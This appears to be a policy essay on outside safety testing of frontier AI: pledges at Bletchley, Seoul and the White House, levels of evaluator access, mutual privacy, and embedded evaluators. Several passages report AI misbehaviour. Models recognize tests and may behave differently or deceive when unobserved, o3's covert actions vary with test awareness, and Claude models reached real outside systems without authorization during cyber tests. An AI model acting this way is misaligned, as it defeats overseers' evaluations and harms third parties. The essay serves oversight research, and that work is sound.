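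Ansell and Gash highlight three starting conditions: the balance of power and resources, the incentives to take part, and the history between the parties. A history of conflict makes cooperation harder, but bitter opponents can still work together if neither can get what it wants alone. Without that dependence, even parties that trust each other may fail to cooperate. Ansell and Gash link success after the work begins to face-to-face talks, growing trust, commitment to the process, a shared understanding of the task, and early "small wins". Skilled leadership and clear ground rules also help.

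Their finding about alternatives is probably the most relevant to AI. Stakeholders have little reason to collaborate if they can reach their goals through a court, a legislature or their own efforts. In a Nevada dispute over a tortoise, collaboration succeeded after a court refused to overturn the animal's emergency listing as an endangered species. A developer that can satisfy customers and officials with its own test results has such an alternative, and is likely to cooperate more fully once those results no longer suffice. The finding would apply poorly to AI if developers gave outsiders deep access while their own results still satisfied everyone.

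The review has serious limits. It covered only English-language literature and overrepresents American cases and disputes over natural resources. Few of the studies measured whether collaboration led to better policy. Most measured whether participants negotiated in good faith, reached consensus or felt satisfied, all of which could happen in a testing partnership that made no model safer. Ansell and Gash also require outsiders to share in decisions, but in most AI partnerships the developer alone decides what to do about a finding.

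### Does a modest first agreement build trust or set a low ceiling?

Huxham and Vangen would usually tell partners who can't agree on deep access to start with something smaller. Ansell and Gash largely agree, and think small wins matter most when the parties distrust each other. If distrustful parties can't foresee any early success, they advise against starting. They also note that small wins may not suit an ambitious goal that the partners can't divide into parts. Judging whether a developer is ready to release a dangerous model might be such a goal, since evaluators who see a tenth of the records may learn little about the rest.

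Meyer and Rowan's argument implies that cooperation will not go far beyond a first agreement, although they do not discuss such agreements. A modest agreement already makes the developer look responsible, and deeper inspection could only put that at risk. They do mention that an organization can answer its critics by promising reform, with the disadvantage that it admits its present structure falls short. OpenAI accepted some of that disadvantage when it called its November arrangements a "first phase", because critics can now compare the second phase with the first.

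Olson and Zeckhauser give another reason to expect a limit on how far cooperation deepens. Once a large power has signed a defence treaty, it can no longer threaten to leave a small ally undefended, which was its best means of making that ally contribute more. Similarly, an evaluator that agrees to shallow access has already let the developer use its name, so it has less leverage to ask for deeper access. A short agreement would reduce the problem, since the evaluator could refuse to renew it. Snyder's dilemma is also a reason to expect a limit, at least for a partner that mainly fears entrapment, because that partner would prefer to keep the terms loose however well the first project went.

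These answers assume different obstacles. If both parties want deep access but doubt each other, an early success helps. If the developer does better with shallow access, as in the incentive model, trust changes its choice only by making deep access a better option, for instance by convincing it that the evaluator will handle a damaging finding fairly. The following observations would help tell the two situations apart.

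| What to observe | If trust is growing | If there is a low ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The next agreement between the same partners | Testers see more or may publish more | Access stays the same, perhaps with more publicity |
| The response to a damaging finding | Access continues and the testers take on harder questions | The developer narrows the terms |
| The departure of key staff | The partnership loses ground | Little changes |
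| A fall in public attention | Access keeps getting deeper | Access stays where it was or shrinks |

We can learn little from the number of agreements. The US centre gained partners and then stopped publishing its research, which could reflect either a limit on how far cooperation can go or a new administration with different aims.

A second agreement with deeper access wouldn't prove that the first one built trust, because the developer may have planned to go further all along. A fairer test would compare partners whose first project succeeded with similar partners whose first project ended for an unrelated reason, such as a model being cancelled. Older industry programmes such as Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety scheme, may have enough history for this comparison. In AI, Transluce's planned follow-on assessment at OpenAI in 2027 could give an early indication.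 Deeper access would be stronger evidence if Transluce's first assessment had been critical.

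## Public pledges that leave the terms open

Some partnerships stall because the parties publicly announce a shared aim without settling what each of them must do. They then lack even a modest first agreement whose terms they could later improve. The best-known example in AI testing is the announcement from the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023.

### What the parties said at Bletchley Park

On 2 November 2023, the summit's second day, government leaders and technology executives met to discuss testing new models. As chair, the UK government set out the outcome in an unsigned statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). The participants were the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, along with ten companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately), including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

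The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. They also acknowledged that models should be tested before and after release. That is the statement's firmest line on pre-deployment testing, but it does not require anyone to hand over a model. Developers accepted a responsibility to devise and conduct safety tests, which they could meet with their own staff. Governments planned to invest in testing and to share results where they could do so safely. The only milestone was that Britain's new institute would have its evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024.

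The statement also leaves unclear which government should test which model. Governments recognised a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", which for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta meant the United States. Governments planned to share the results with countries where a model would be in use, so Britain could hope to see them. The statement also preserves the responsibility of those countries to protect their own citizens, which gave Britain grounds to ask for a model, but nothing in the text obliged an American company to agree.

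British officials described the outcome in stronger terms. In a press release, the UK government (2023) announced that countries and companies had "agreed a ground-breaking plan on AI safety testing". On the web page that introduces the statement, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), it wrote that the participants "have agreed to collaborate" on testing. Its *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presents the institute as Britain's contribution to a collaboration that leaders and companies had agreed to. If there was a fuller plan, with a list of models or rules on access, neither the government nor the companies published it.

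### The dispute of April 2024

Nearly six months later, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the British institute pre-release access to their models. London-based Google DeepMind had given some access. The story may have missed private arrangements, since companies and testers rarely discuss unreleased models, but two of the replies came close to confirming the report.

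Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. This is a reasonable objection to duplicate testing, since a single model could have faced eleven rounds of tests if every government at the Bletchley session had wanted its own. Clegg's position also fits the statement's wording about models developed within a country. But the American institute had no testing agreement with any developer until August 2024, and Meta was still not among the five companies working with the US centre in the summer of 2026. Preferring one government tester explains why a company would turn down the others, but not why it would have no agreement with the one it prefers.

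Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing a nice idea that was very difficult to implement. Anthropic then did some of it, starting with the British tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that summer, and OpenAI later reached an agreement with Britain. *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* (Olson, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Rishi Sunak, who had hosted the summit as prime minister, said companies like OpenAI were "working really well" with the testers in London. Sunak had reason to speak well of the arrangement, because the institute was his project and he had by then become an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. Still, the Claude tests show that at least one of the three companies opened its models to British testers before release.

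### A broken promise or an indefinite one?

Whether the companies broke their word depends on which document we treat as the promise. Anyone who read only the press release would think the companies had agreed to a plan for testing before release and three of them had failed to carry it out. The companies do not appear to have corrected that impression at the time. They had also joined governments in acknowledging that tests should happen before release, which is hard to reconcile with giving the host country's testers nothing to test.

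The statement itself better supports the view that there was no definite promise. A company could test its own model and share nothing with Britain without contradicting any sentence in it. I would conclude that a company had broken a promise only if I saw something more specific, such as a letter offering the British institute the company's next model.

The companies still bear some responsibility. In the earlier incentive model, a developer earned the same credit for shallow access as for deep access. At Bletchley, developers could earn credit before giving any access. The government also benefited, because it could end its summit with an agreement. So neither side had much reason to insist on wording that would show how little they had settled.

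The vague wording may have attracted more companies than a text with access terms would have. Huxham and Vangen found that partners often start with language no one could object to. But Britain then had to negotiate access company by company, with no agreed minimum. In April 2024, as far as was publicly known, its dealings with the three companies had stalled after the pledge and before any terms were agreed.

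### The Seoul commitments set a date

In May 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had accepted. This pledge was more precise than the previous one in one respect, since each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set out how the company would handle severe risks from its models.

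Anyone could check whether a company had kept its promise to publish a framework by the French summit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit began, so the deadline can't have prompted those. Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the days before the French summit, which suggests that the date mattered to them. xAI released a draft as the summit opened, and observers could argue over whether it counted. Several smaller signatories had published no framework by then.

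The commitments were much looser about outside testing. Companies were to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". They were also to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing risks, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by disclosing that.

The most demanding clause was a promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the model's risks below certain thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds and would usually hold the evidence about whether a model had crossed them. Outsiders could check that a company had a framework long before they could know whether the company had followed it.

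### The White House Accord, layer by layer

The White House Accord of September 2026, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", came less than three weeks after Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to let outside evaluators into their companies. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reports that President Trump signed it with Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk. The accord is therefore clearer than the Bletchley statement about who made the promises. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the US centre, did not sign.

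The companies promised four layers of control. On 3 December 2026 they met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates for the first steps. The White House published these steps, listing Musk's company as SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the wording. In the table, "alignment" means whether a model acts as its developer intends.

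| Layer | Promise in September | Next step agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | "Robust" controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process for introducing controls by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | A team with the power to check that the controls work and to make sure the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
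| Outside auditor | An independent auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December |
| Board review | An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal and external reviewers and ensures that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to have the committee meet by 31 January to review compliance |

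The first layer covers training as well as testing before release, but each company decides what counts as "robust". The third layer depends on that decision because the auditor checks whether the controls work as intended, so a company could pass with weak controls that work as designed. The December wording has the auditor monitor "model safety", which might imply a wider job or might just be looser drafting.

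The December dates are mostly for setup. A company could announce a process, form a team, hire an auditor and hold a board meeting without anyone testing a control. This order makes sense, since an auditor can't examine controls that don't exist yet, but there is no date for the first audit. If the companies stop after these steps, the result would be decoupling, with a formal safety structure but little change in how they develop models.

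News reports have again made the promise sound firmer than its wording. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) describes firm deadlines and a board meeting that companies "must" hold, but the White House wrote that they "will aim" to hold it. The Semafor report in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) more carefully says that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding accord. That seems right, because the signatories had dates within ten weeks, whereas the Bletchley participants had published no terms after nearly six months. One likely reason is that the accord has a task force to follow it up. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had adopted its charter by mid-October.

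### What the accord leaves undefined

The most disputed gap is the choice of auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her example is an evaluator that reviews controls it helped design. Another evaluator might agree to examine so little that customers mistake its narrow findings for an endorsement of the whole system. Two developers could both keep the promise even if one audit were far more rigorous than the other.

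Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from rules that favour accredited auditors. The technology auditor who wrote Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) might gain too. He or she also asks for rules, and argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut. Their commercial interest is a reason to question the remedy, but the accord's wording clearly shows the gap. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the accord neither establishes a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method.

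The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* regards the same freedom as a strength, because companies can choose specialist auditors without waiting for the government to license them. That is a fair point about licensing, but customers and officials can judge a company's choice only if they know whom it chose, what the auditor examined and what other business the two have together. Requiring companies to disclose those facts would solve much of this problem without licensing.

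The third layer also does not specify whether an auditor may see training records, interview staff or use a model with its safeguards removed. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and the accord gives neither the public nor the government a right to read them. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they could settle these points later, but they would then be writing the rules for their own audits.

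There is no stated penalty either. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, noted that the pact raised questions about enforcement even before its release. The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might be able to punish a company that breaks a public commitment. If so, the pact could have some legal force despite being voluntary. But the agency would have to show what the company had promised, which is difficult when the promise uses words such as "robust" and "independent".

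### What the signatories had done by early December

All six companies had agreed to the December dates, which had not yet arrived. CNA lists the same next steps for every company and does not list any layer as completed. It is therefore too early to say that Google, Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX has stalled.

Anthropic and OpenAI had gone further by bringing in outside evaluators, but it isn't clear that this satisfies the third layer. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic could let it examine the company's controls, although the accord calls for an assessment of them, not just access. At OpenAI, the closest match is probably METR's still unscheduled assessment of the company's monitoring systems. The accord doesn't specify what an assessment must include, so either company could reasonably claim to have started on the third layer, and a critic could reasonably disagree.

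### A checklist for pledges

A pledge can be narrow and still be definite. If a company promised to let one institute test one model for a week, everyone could tell whether it had kept its promise. The Seoul deadline worked for the same reason. If negotiators can settle only a few terms, they should start with who must provide what, and by when, because rules on reporting or penalties have nothing to apply to without them. Answers other than the samples below could work equally well.

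| Term | Question to settle | An answer that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Who must act? | Each company that signs |
| Models | Which models does the pledge cover? | Every new model that beats the company's previous best on a named test |
| Evaluator | Who may do the work, and which ties disqualify them? | A body from an agreed list that did not help design the controls |
| Access | What may the evaluator see and use? | The final model, a version without safeguards, and the company's own test results |
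| Date | When must access begin, and how long must it last? | At least 30 days before release, for at least three weeks |
| Reporting | Who receives the findings, and what may the company remove? | The full report goes to a government institute and a summary to the public, with every removal marked |
| Response | What must the company do about a finding? | Publish a reply within 30 days, stating what it will change or why it will change nothing |
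| Exceptions | When may a party refuse, delay or leave? | Only for listed reasons, with public notice |
| Judgement | Who decides whether the company kept its promise, and what happens if it did not? | A named body publishes a yearly verdict, and a company that fails loses its right to claim membership |

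## How much of a model outside testers get to see

Access is one line on that checklist, but it varies widely. One evaluator may get a chat window for a week, while another gets two months with the model's inner workings and training records. If both report finding no danger, the second report is much stronger evidence.

### What each kind of access lets a tester conclude

Evaluators without early access can test a model only after its public release. By then, the product's safeguards hide what the underlying model can do, and any danger evaluators find is already in a product people are using. Most of the entries below come from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025). The entry on staff reflects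 METR's request for private interviews.

| What the evaluator gets | What it can then find out |
|---|---|
| Queries before release | Whether the model readily does something dangerous, while the developer can still act on it |
| A version with reduced safeguards | Whether a refusal hides an ability, and how much the safeguards achieve |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether the model failed a task or held back, and whether it mentioned being tested |
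| Fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's own examples) | Whether a little training brings out an ability that questions alone do not |
| Internals, such as activations (the numbers a model computes while it works on an answer) | Whether the model registers something it does not write down |
| Training records | Whether a good score reflects general ability or memory of similar examples |
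| Internal documents and test results | Whether the developer's public safety claims match its own evidence |
| Conversations with staff | Whether people follow the procedures in the documents |
| More time before release | Whether a danger stays hidden after the evaluator has built new tests and repeated failed ones |

One working demonstration is enough to show that a model is dangerous, so queries alone can do it, but showing that a model is probably safe takes much more evidence. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who runs the task 100 times has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it succeed, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance. A cap on queries can therefore be the only reason an evaluator finds no danger. For tasks with short answers, the developer can help by revealing the probability the model gives to each possible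 next word. The evaluator can then measure how likely a rare answer is without having to see the model produce it.

Outside testers need training records to interpret a model's results, even when nobody is auditing the data. Bucknall and colleagues cite GPT-4, which impressed researchers in 2023 by drawing a unicorn in a specialist graphics language. The drawing is less impressive if the training data contained many like it, but outsiders could not check.

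Evaluators sometimes get an assurance instead of evidence. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was better than no information, but METR still had to trust that the attestation was accurate.

Evaluators also need to know that the model they tested is the one the public will get. A developer could test a cautious version and release a more capable one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. This seems to be one of the easiest improvements to make.

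### Three levels and two kinds of error

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have deeper access so that they make fewer errors of two kinds. In a false negative, the evaluator misses a dangerous ability. In a false positive, it overestimates the danger, perhaps because it had no time to repeat a misleading test. Developers have an interest in avoiding false positives, so deeper access would also benefit them.

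The framework separates access to the model, information about it, and time. It then combines them into three access levels (AL), each including everything in the previous one.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, versions from different points in training, a version without safety training, written reasoning, and filters that the evaluator can switch off | Topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, how its safeguards perform, and statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
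| AL2 | Fine-tuning, next-word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the filters' responses | Settings used in the product and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Full internals, direct access to the filters, and fine-tuning towards goals the evaluator defines | The make-up of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | A release decision that depends on the result |

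The three parts can partly make up for one another. A developer with little time to spare could reveal next-word probabilities, which let evaluators get firmer results from fewer queries. But more documents can't replace access to the model's internals if the evaluator is looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. An evaluator with only three days to read also can't make much use of a large set of documents.

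Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" of the leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic already provide parts of it, having given the British and American institutes several versions of their filters, along with details of how the filters work and their known weaknesses. This fits the earlier prediction that developers will give outside testers the most access when the faults being tested for can be repaired quickly.

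Other arrangements have failed to meet even AL1. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, whereas AL1 calls for about four weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to model internals, training data and internal results as "highly limited". It also notes that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors, so readers cannot ask them what they saw.

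The levels are useful terms for describing access, but they are based on published reports, expert discussions and judgement. No experiment shows how many more dangers an evaluator would catch at AL2 than at AL1. The best results for methods that use a model's internals come from openly available models, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tested a closed model with full access.

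### The same model from outside and inside

Apollo Research makes a more specific argument for deeper access in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). Black-box access lets testers see only what a model writes, while white-box access lets them examine its internals and grey-box access lets them examine some of those internals. Apollo is concerned about evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes a test and behaves differently as a result. A model that is also capable of deception could pass its tests and misbehave later.

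Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Mythos Preview was aware of being tested. The model's written reasoning showed this awareness at a rate of 0.8 per cent. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals found awareness that it had not written down at a rate of 6.5 per cent.

This difference could affect an evaluator's verdict. Suppose, as an invented example, that an evaluator runs 1,000 tests on a model with those two rates and will pass it if it would deceive a real user in no more than 2 per cent of cases. The model deceives in 5 tests, or 0.5 per cent. With black-box access, the evaluator reads the reasoning and finds 8 other tests in which the model mentioned being tested. Even if the model would have deceived a real user in all 8, the total would be 13 in 1,000, or 1.3 per cent, so it passes.

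With grey-box access to the activations, the evaluator finds another 65 tests in which the model seems to have recognized that it was being tested but didn't write this down. The worst case is now 78 in 1,000, or 7.8 per cent. The model's behaviour hasn't changed, but the evaluator can no longer tell whether the true rate is below 2 per cent. To find out, the evaluator would have to suppress the model's awareness of being tested and repeat the tests, which requires altering the internals as well as reading them.

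The worst case is unlikely, but awareness of being tested does seem to change a model's behaviour. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo tested the model o3 for covert actions. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted it. An evaluator that could read the reasoning but not edit it would have seen only the 13.2 per cent rate.

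Evidence from a model's internals can also mislead. Another of Anthropic's methods found signs of awareness that the model had not put in writing 16 per cent of the time, but a tool designed to detect awareness may also respond to something that only resembles it. So deeper access could remove false negatives but add false positives unless evaluators also get time to check the results.

Apollo Research asks for three things:

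- a minimum standard of raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, relevant tools and activations;
- the means to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, wherever the developer does this in its own tests;
- the same access for outside evaluators as for the developer's own, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works equally well.

The minimum standard goes beyond AL2 because it includes access to activations, which Charnock and colleagues leave until AL3. A developer could therefore provide everything in AL2, and the evaluator in the example still couldn't see the 65 doubtful tests.

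Equal access is probably the most practical request, because the parties wouldn't have to renegotiate a list whenever methods change. But a developer that never examines its own model's internals wouldn't have to let outsiders examine them either. Apollo also has an interest in deeper access, which would make its work more valuable because it specialises in detecting deception. The o3 and Mythos results are still good evidence, and the developer took part in the work behind each.

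### Why developers hold back

The most serious worry is theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who steals them can run a copy. More limited access can also leak information. Outsiders can use next-word probabilities to work out facts about a model's size and design, and activations may reveal more. A malicious evaluator could also use a version without safeguards to help with a cyberattack.

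Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a rival could gain a lot from a description of a new method. An evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally pass know-how between them. Sharing training data raises legal concerns because it can contain users' private information. A developer may also want to hide its data to guard against copyright claims, but that is a much weaker reason to refuse a safety evaluator.

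Outside testing also takes time. Someone has to set up the accounts, supervise the work and answer questions, and the people who know how to do this securely may be busy with the release. A four-week test can delay that release. If the developer keeps improving the model during the test, the evaluators may finish with results for a version that nobody will use.

Each of these reasons supports a different limit. Fear of theft is a reason to keep the model on the developer's own servers, where evaluators can still study its activations. Trade secrecy is a reason to withhold the model's design, but a weaker reason to withhold the developer's own safety results, since the developer can remove sensitive details from them. Charnock and colleagues argue that temporary accounts, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and a dedicated contact person could address most of these concerns, as they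 do in other industries. This is plausible for AL2 but less certain for AL3, which few people have tried.

A developer that mainly feared a damaging finding could give all the same reasons. Its motives are easier to judge from how it responds when someone offers a workable way to protect its secrets.

### What evaluators hide from developers

Evaluators also have secrets, mainly their test questions. If the questions get into a model's training data, the model may score well only because it has seen the answers. Even without the questions, a developer that knows the scoring method can train its model to score well without making it safer. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars had software that detected official emissions tests and changed how the engine ran. Some questions, such as those about cyberattacks, are also dangerous in themselves.

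Bucknall and colleagues call the combined difficulty a "mutual privacy problem". Let P be what a party wants to keep private and R what it requires from the other, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. The problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

In the first overlap, the evaluator needs something the developer wants to hide, such as training data. In the second, the developer wants to know that evaluators are keeping to the agreed limits and protecting what they receive. The easiest way to check is to watch them work, which lets the developer see the test questions even if it has no wish to read them.

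Outside tests usually run through the developer's own servers, so the developer could record every question. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no data, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether evaluators get this promise or could verify it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested o3 on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private one away from OpenAI's servers. Evaluators rarely have the bargaining power to demand better terms, since a developer can refuse to work with them.

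Keeping its methods secret can also limit what an evaluator finds. After METR's predecessor tested an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could offer most of that help by giving evaluators better access and information. The evaluator might waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but its findings would be more independent.

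### Secure rooms, remote access and sealed chips

Most technical safeguards protect the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's. A secure room on the developer's premises, with escorts and screened visitors, makes documents hard to copy. Visitors can still remember what they read, though, and the developer can see which documents they asked for.

Remote execution lets an evaluator test a model without visiting the developer. The evaluator sends its tests to the developer's servers and gets back results, which can include activations, while the weights stay on the servers. The evaluator still has to trust the developer to run the right version of the model and not to record the questions. In one proposed system, the developer would have to read and approve all of the evaluator's code, which would protect the model but expose the test.

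Cryptography might reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data behind it. But in the proposals for AI audits that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed, the developer can see the whole audit, and the cryptographic calculations are still too slow for very large models.

Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer chip, come closer to protecting both sides. A test can run on a model inside one without either owner seeing the other's material. However, an early demonstration ran only a standard benchmark, showed the evaluator the model's architecture, and required all the parties to be online at once.

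Letting a trusted intermediary see everything would require no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to agree on whom to trust.

NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement on 27 March between CAISI, the US government's testing centre, and the nonprofit OpenMined. It covers evaluations in which the model, the data or the test must stay confidential. OpenMined's PySyft software lets researchers analyse private data without seeing or copying it, according to Executive Gov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. The agreement is promising because it covers the tester's secrets as well as the developer's. However, it commits the two bodies only to research, and the announcement names no developer that will open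 a model this way. The parties would still have to decide which questions an evaluator may ask, even if the software worked perfectly.

### What "appropriate" leaves open

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closest to an official list of what outside evaluators should get. It promises them "adequate" access, including to the model version with the fewest safeguards and, "as appropriate", to activations, next-word scores and written reasoning. It also forbids developers to store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, which addresses at least part of the mutual privacy problem.

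The code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing a risk. A developer may meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three routes to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but the code does not specify when each one is enough. Using the code's own words, a developer could call query access suitable for a test of deception, and Apollo could reply that access to activations is necessary. Apollo wants official guidelines to settle what the state of the art includes.

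The code is more specific about time, giving at least 20 business days as an example of what suits most tests. Yet a developer can go without outside evaluators if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but fails to appoint a qualified one. It must then account for the added uncertainty. The European Commission can also demand access itself, and the regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, again ties that access to what is "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation".

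### When testing itself halts the partnership

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that outside testing of its models had caused harm. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside firm that helps evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic believed the environment had no internet connection, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In six test runs, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.

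Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. It notified Irregular and the three organizations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. The harmful runs were a tiny fraction of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. But none of the organizations Anthropic reached had noticed them, even though the earliest incidents dated back to April.

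Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the external evaluations had resumed by 31 August. The post gives no restart date, but the halt lasted at most 39 days. Reuters reported that it lasted "several weeks", a phrase the post uses for a separate pause in some of Anthropic's training. Internal evaluations stopped only briefly.

Testing had stalled during those weeks because continuing without knowing whether other environments were open to the internet would have been reckless. Still, the halt shows how little control outside evaluators have over their own work. Anthropic decided when they had to stop and what they had to do before resuming, and a mistake involving one firm interrupted the work of others.

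Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept new practices. By default, tests must run in a sealed environment, which the evaluator checks before every evaluation. The model must be given written instructions on what is out of bounds, and a monitor must end any run that goes out of bounds. Anthropic adopted the same rules itself, and admitted that its earlier security drive had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". The rules are sensible, but they add fixed costs that will be harder for a small nonprofit to bear than for a large firm.

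Developers now have a stronger reason to monitor evaluators, which makes the mutual privacy problem harder because monitoring can leak test questions. Under Anthropic's rules, the evaluator runs the monitor, which helps. But the questions still pass through Anthropic's servers, so the evaluator has to trust Anthropic not to keep them. Anthropic also has to rely on the evaluator's monitor to stop a run in time.

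## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring in embedded evaluators with access much like an employee's. Anthropic announced its terms with METR 33 days later. OpenAI took 65 days to announce agreements with four evaluators and gave them narrower access.

### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his pledge on 12 September, when he called on the industry to slow AI progress. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan. They would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments and assess how well its models were aligned, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Reuters quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators should have the right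 to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match the pledge, and a few days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

OpenAI also said that month that it wanted developers and assessors to agree on scope and access before any testing, and developers to be able to protect sensitive information. These are ordinary conditions for an audit, but they fit poorly with Altman's phrase "employee-like access", because an employee who notices a problem can usually follow it into an area that nobody listed in advance. Much of the later dispute about OpenAI's terms is about this difference.

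Anthropic's plan also had gaps. It named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator before the two companies had settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. CNBC (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that no standards existed yet for either question. Evaluators proposed their own minimum conditions in a public letter, asking for broad access, control over their findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

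### The October negotiations

On 5 October, about three weeks after the pledges, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed Reuters sources. The companies feared that published findings would reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

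Either measure would weaken the evaluation. Engineers are less likely to speak frankly about a failed test if someone from the company is observing. A ban on working for two developers would be hard on a small field, since METR, which works with both companies, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC.

By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, according to one person who spoke to Reuters. It isn't clear what changed the company's position. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact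 confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether there had been major redactions.

Much of the story holds up despite these replies. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. Even if OpenAI gave up approval of the full text, it could still remove the evidence behind a finding.

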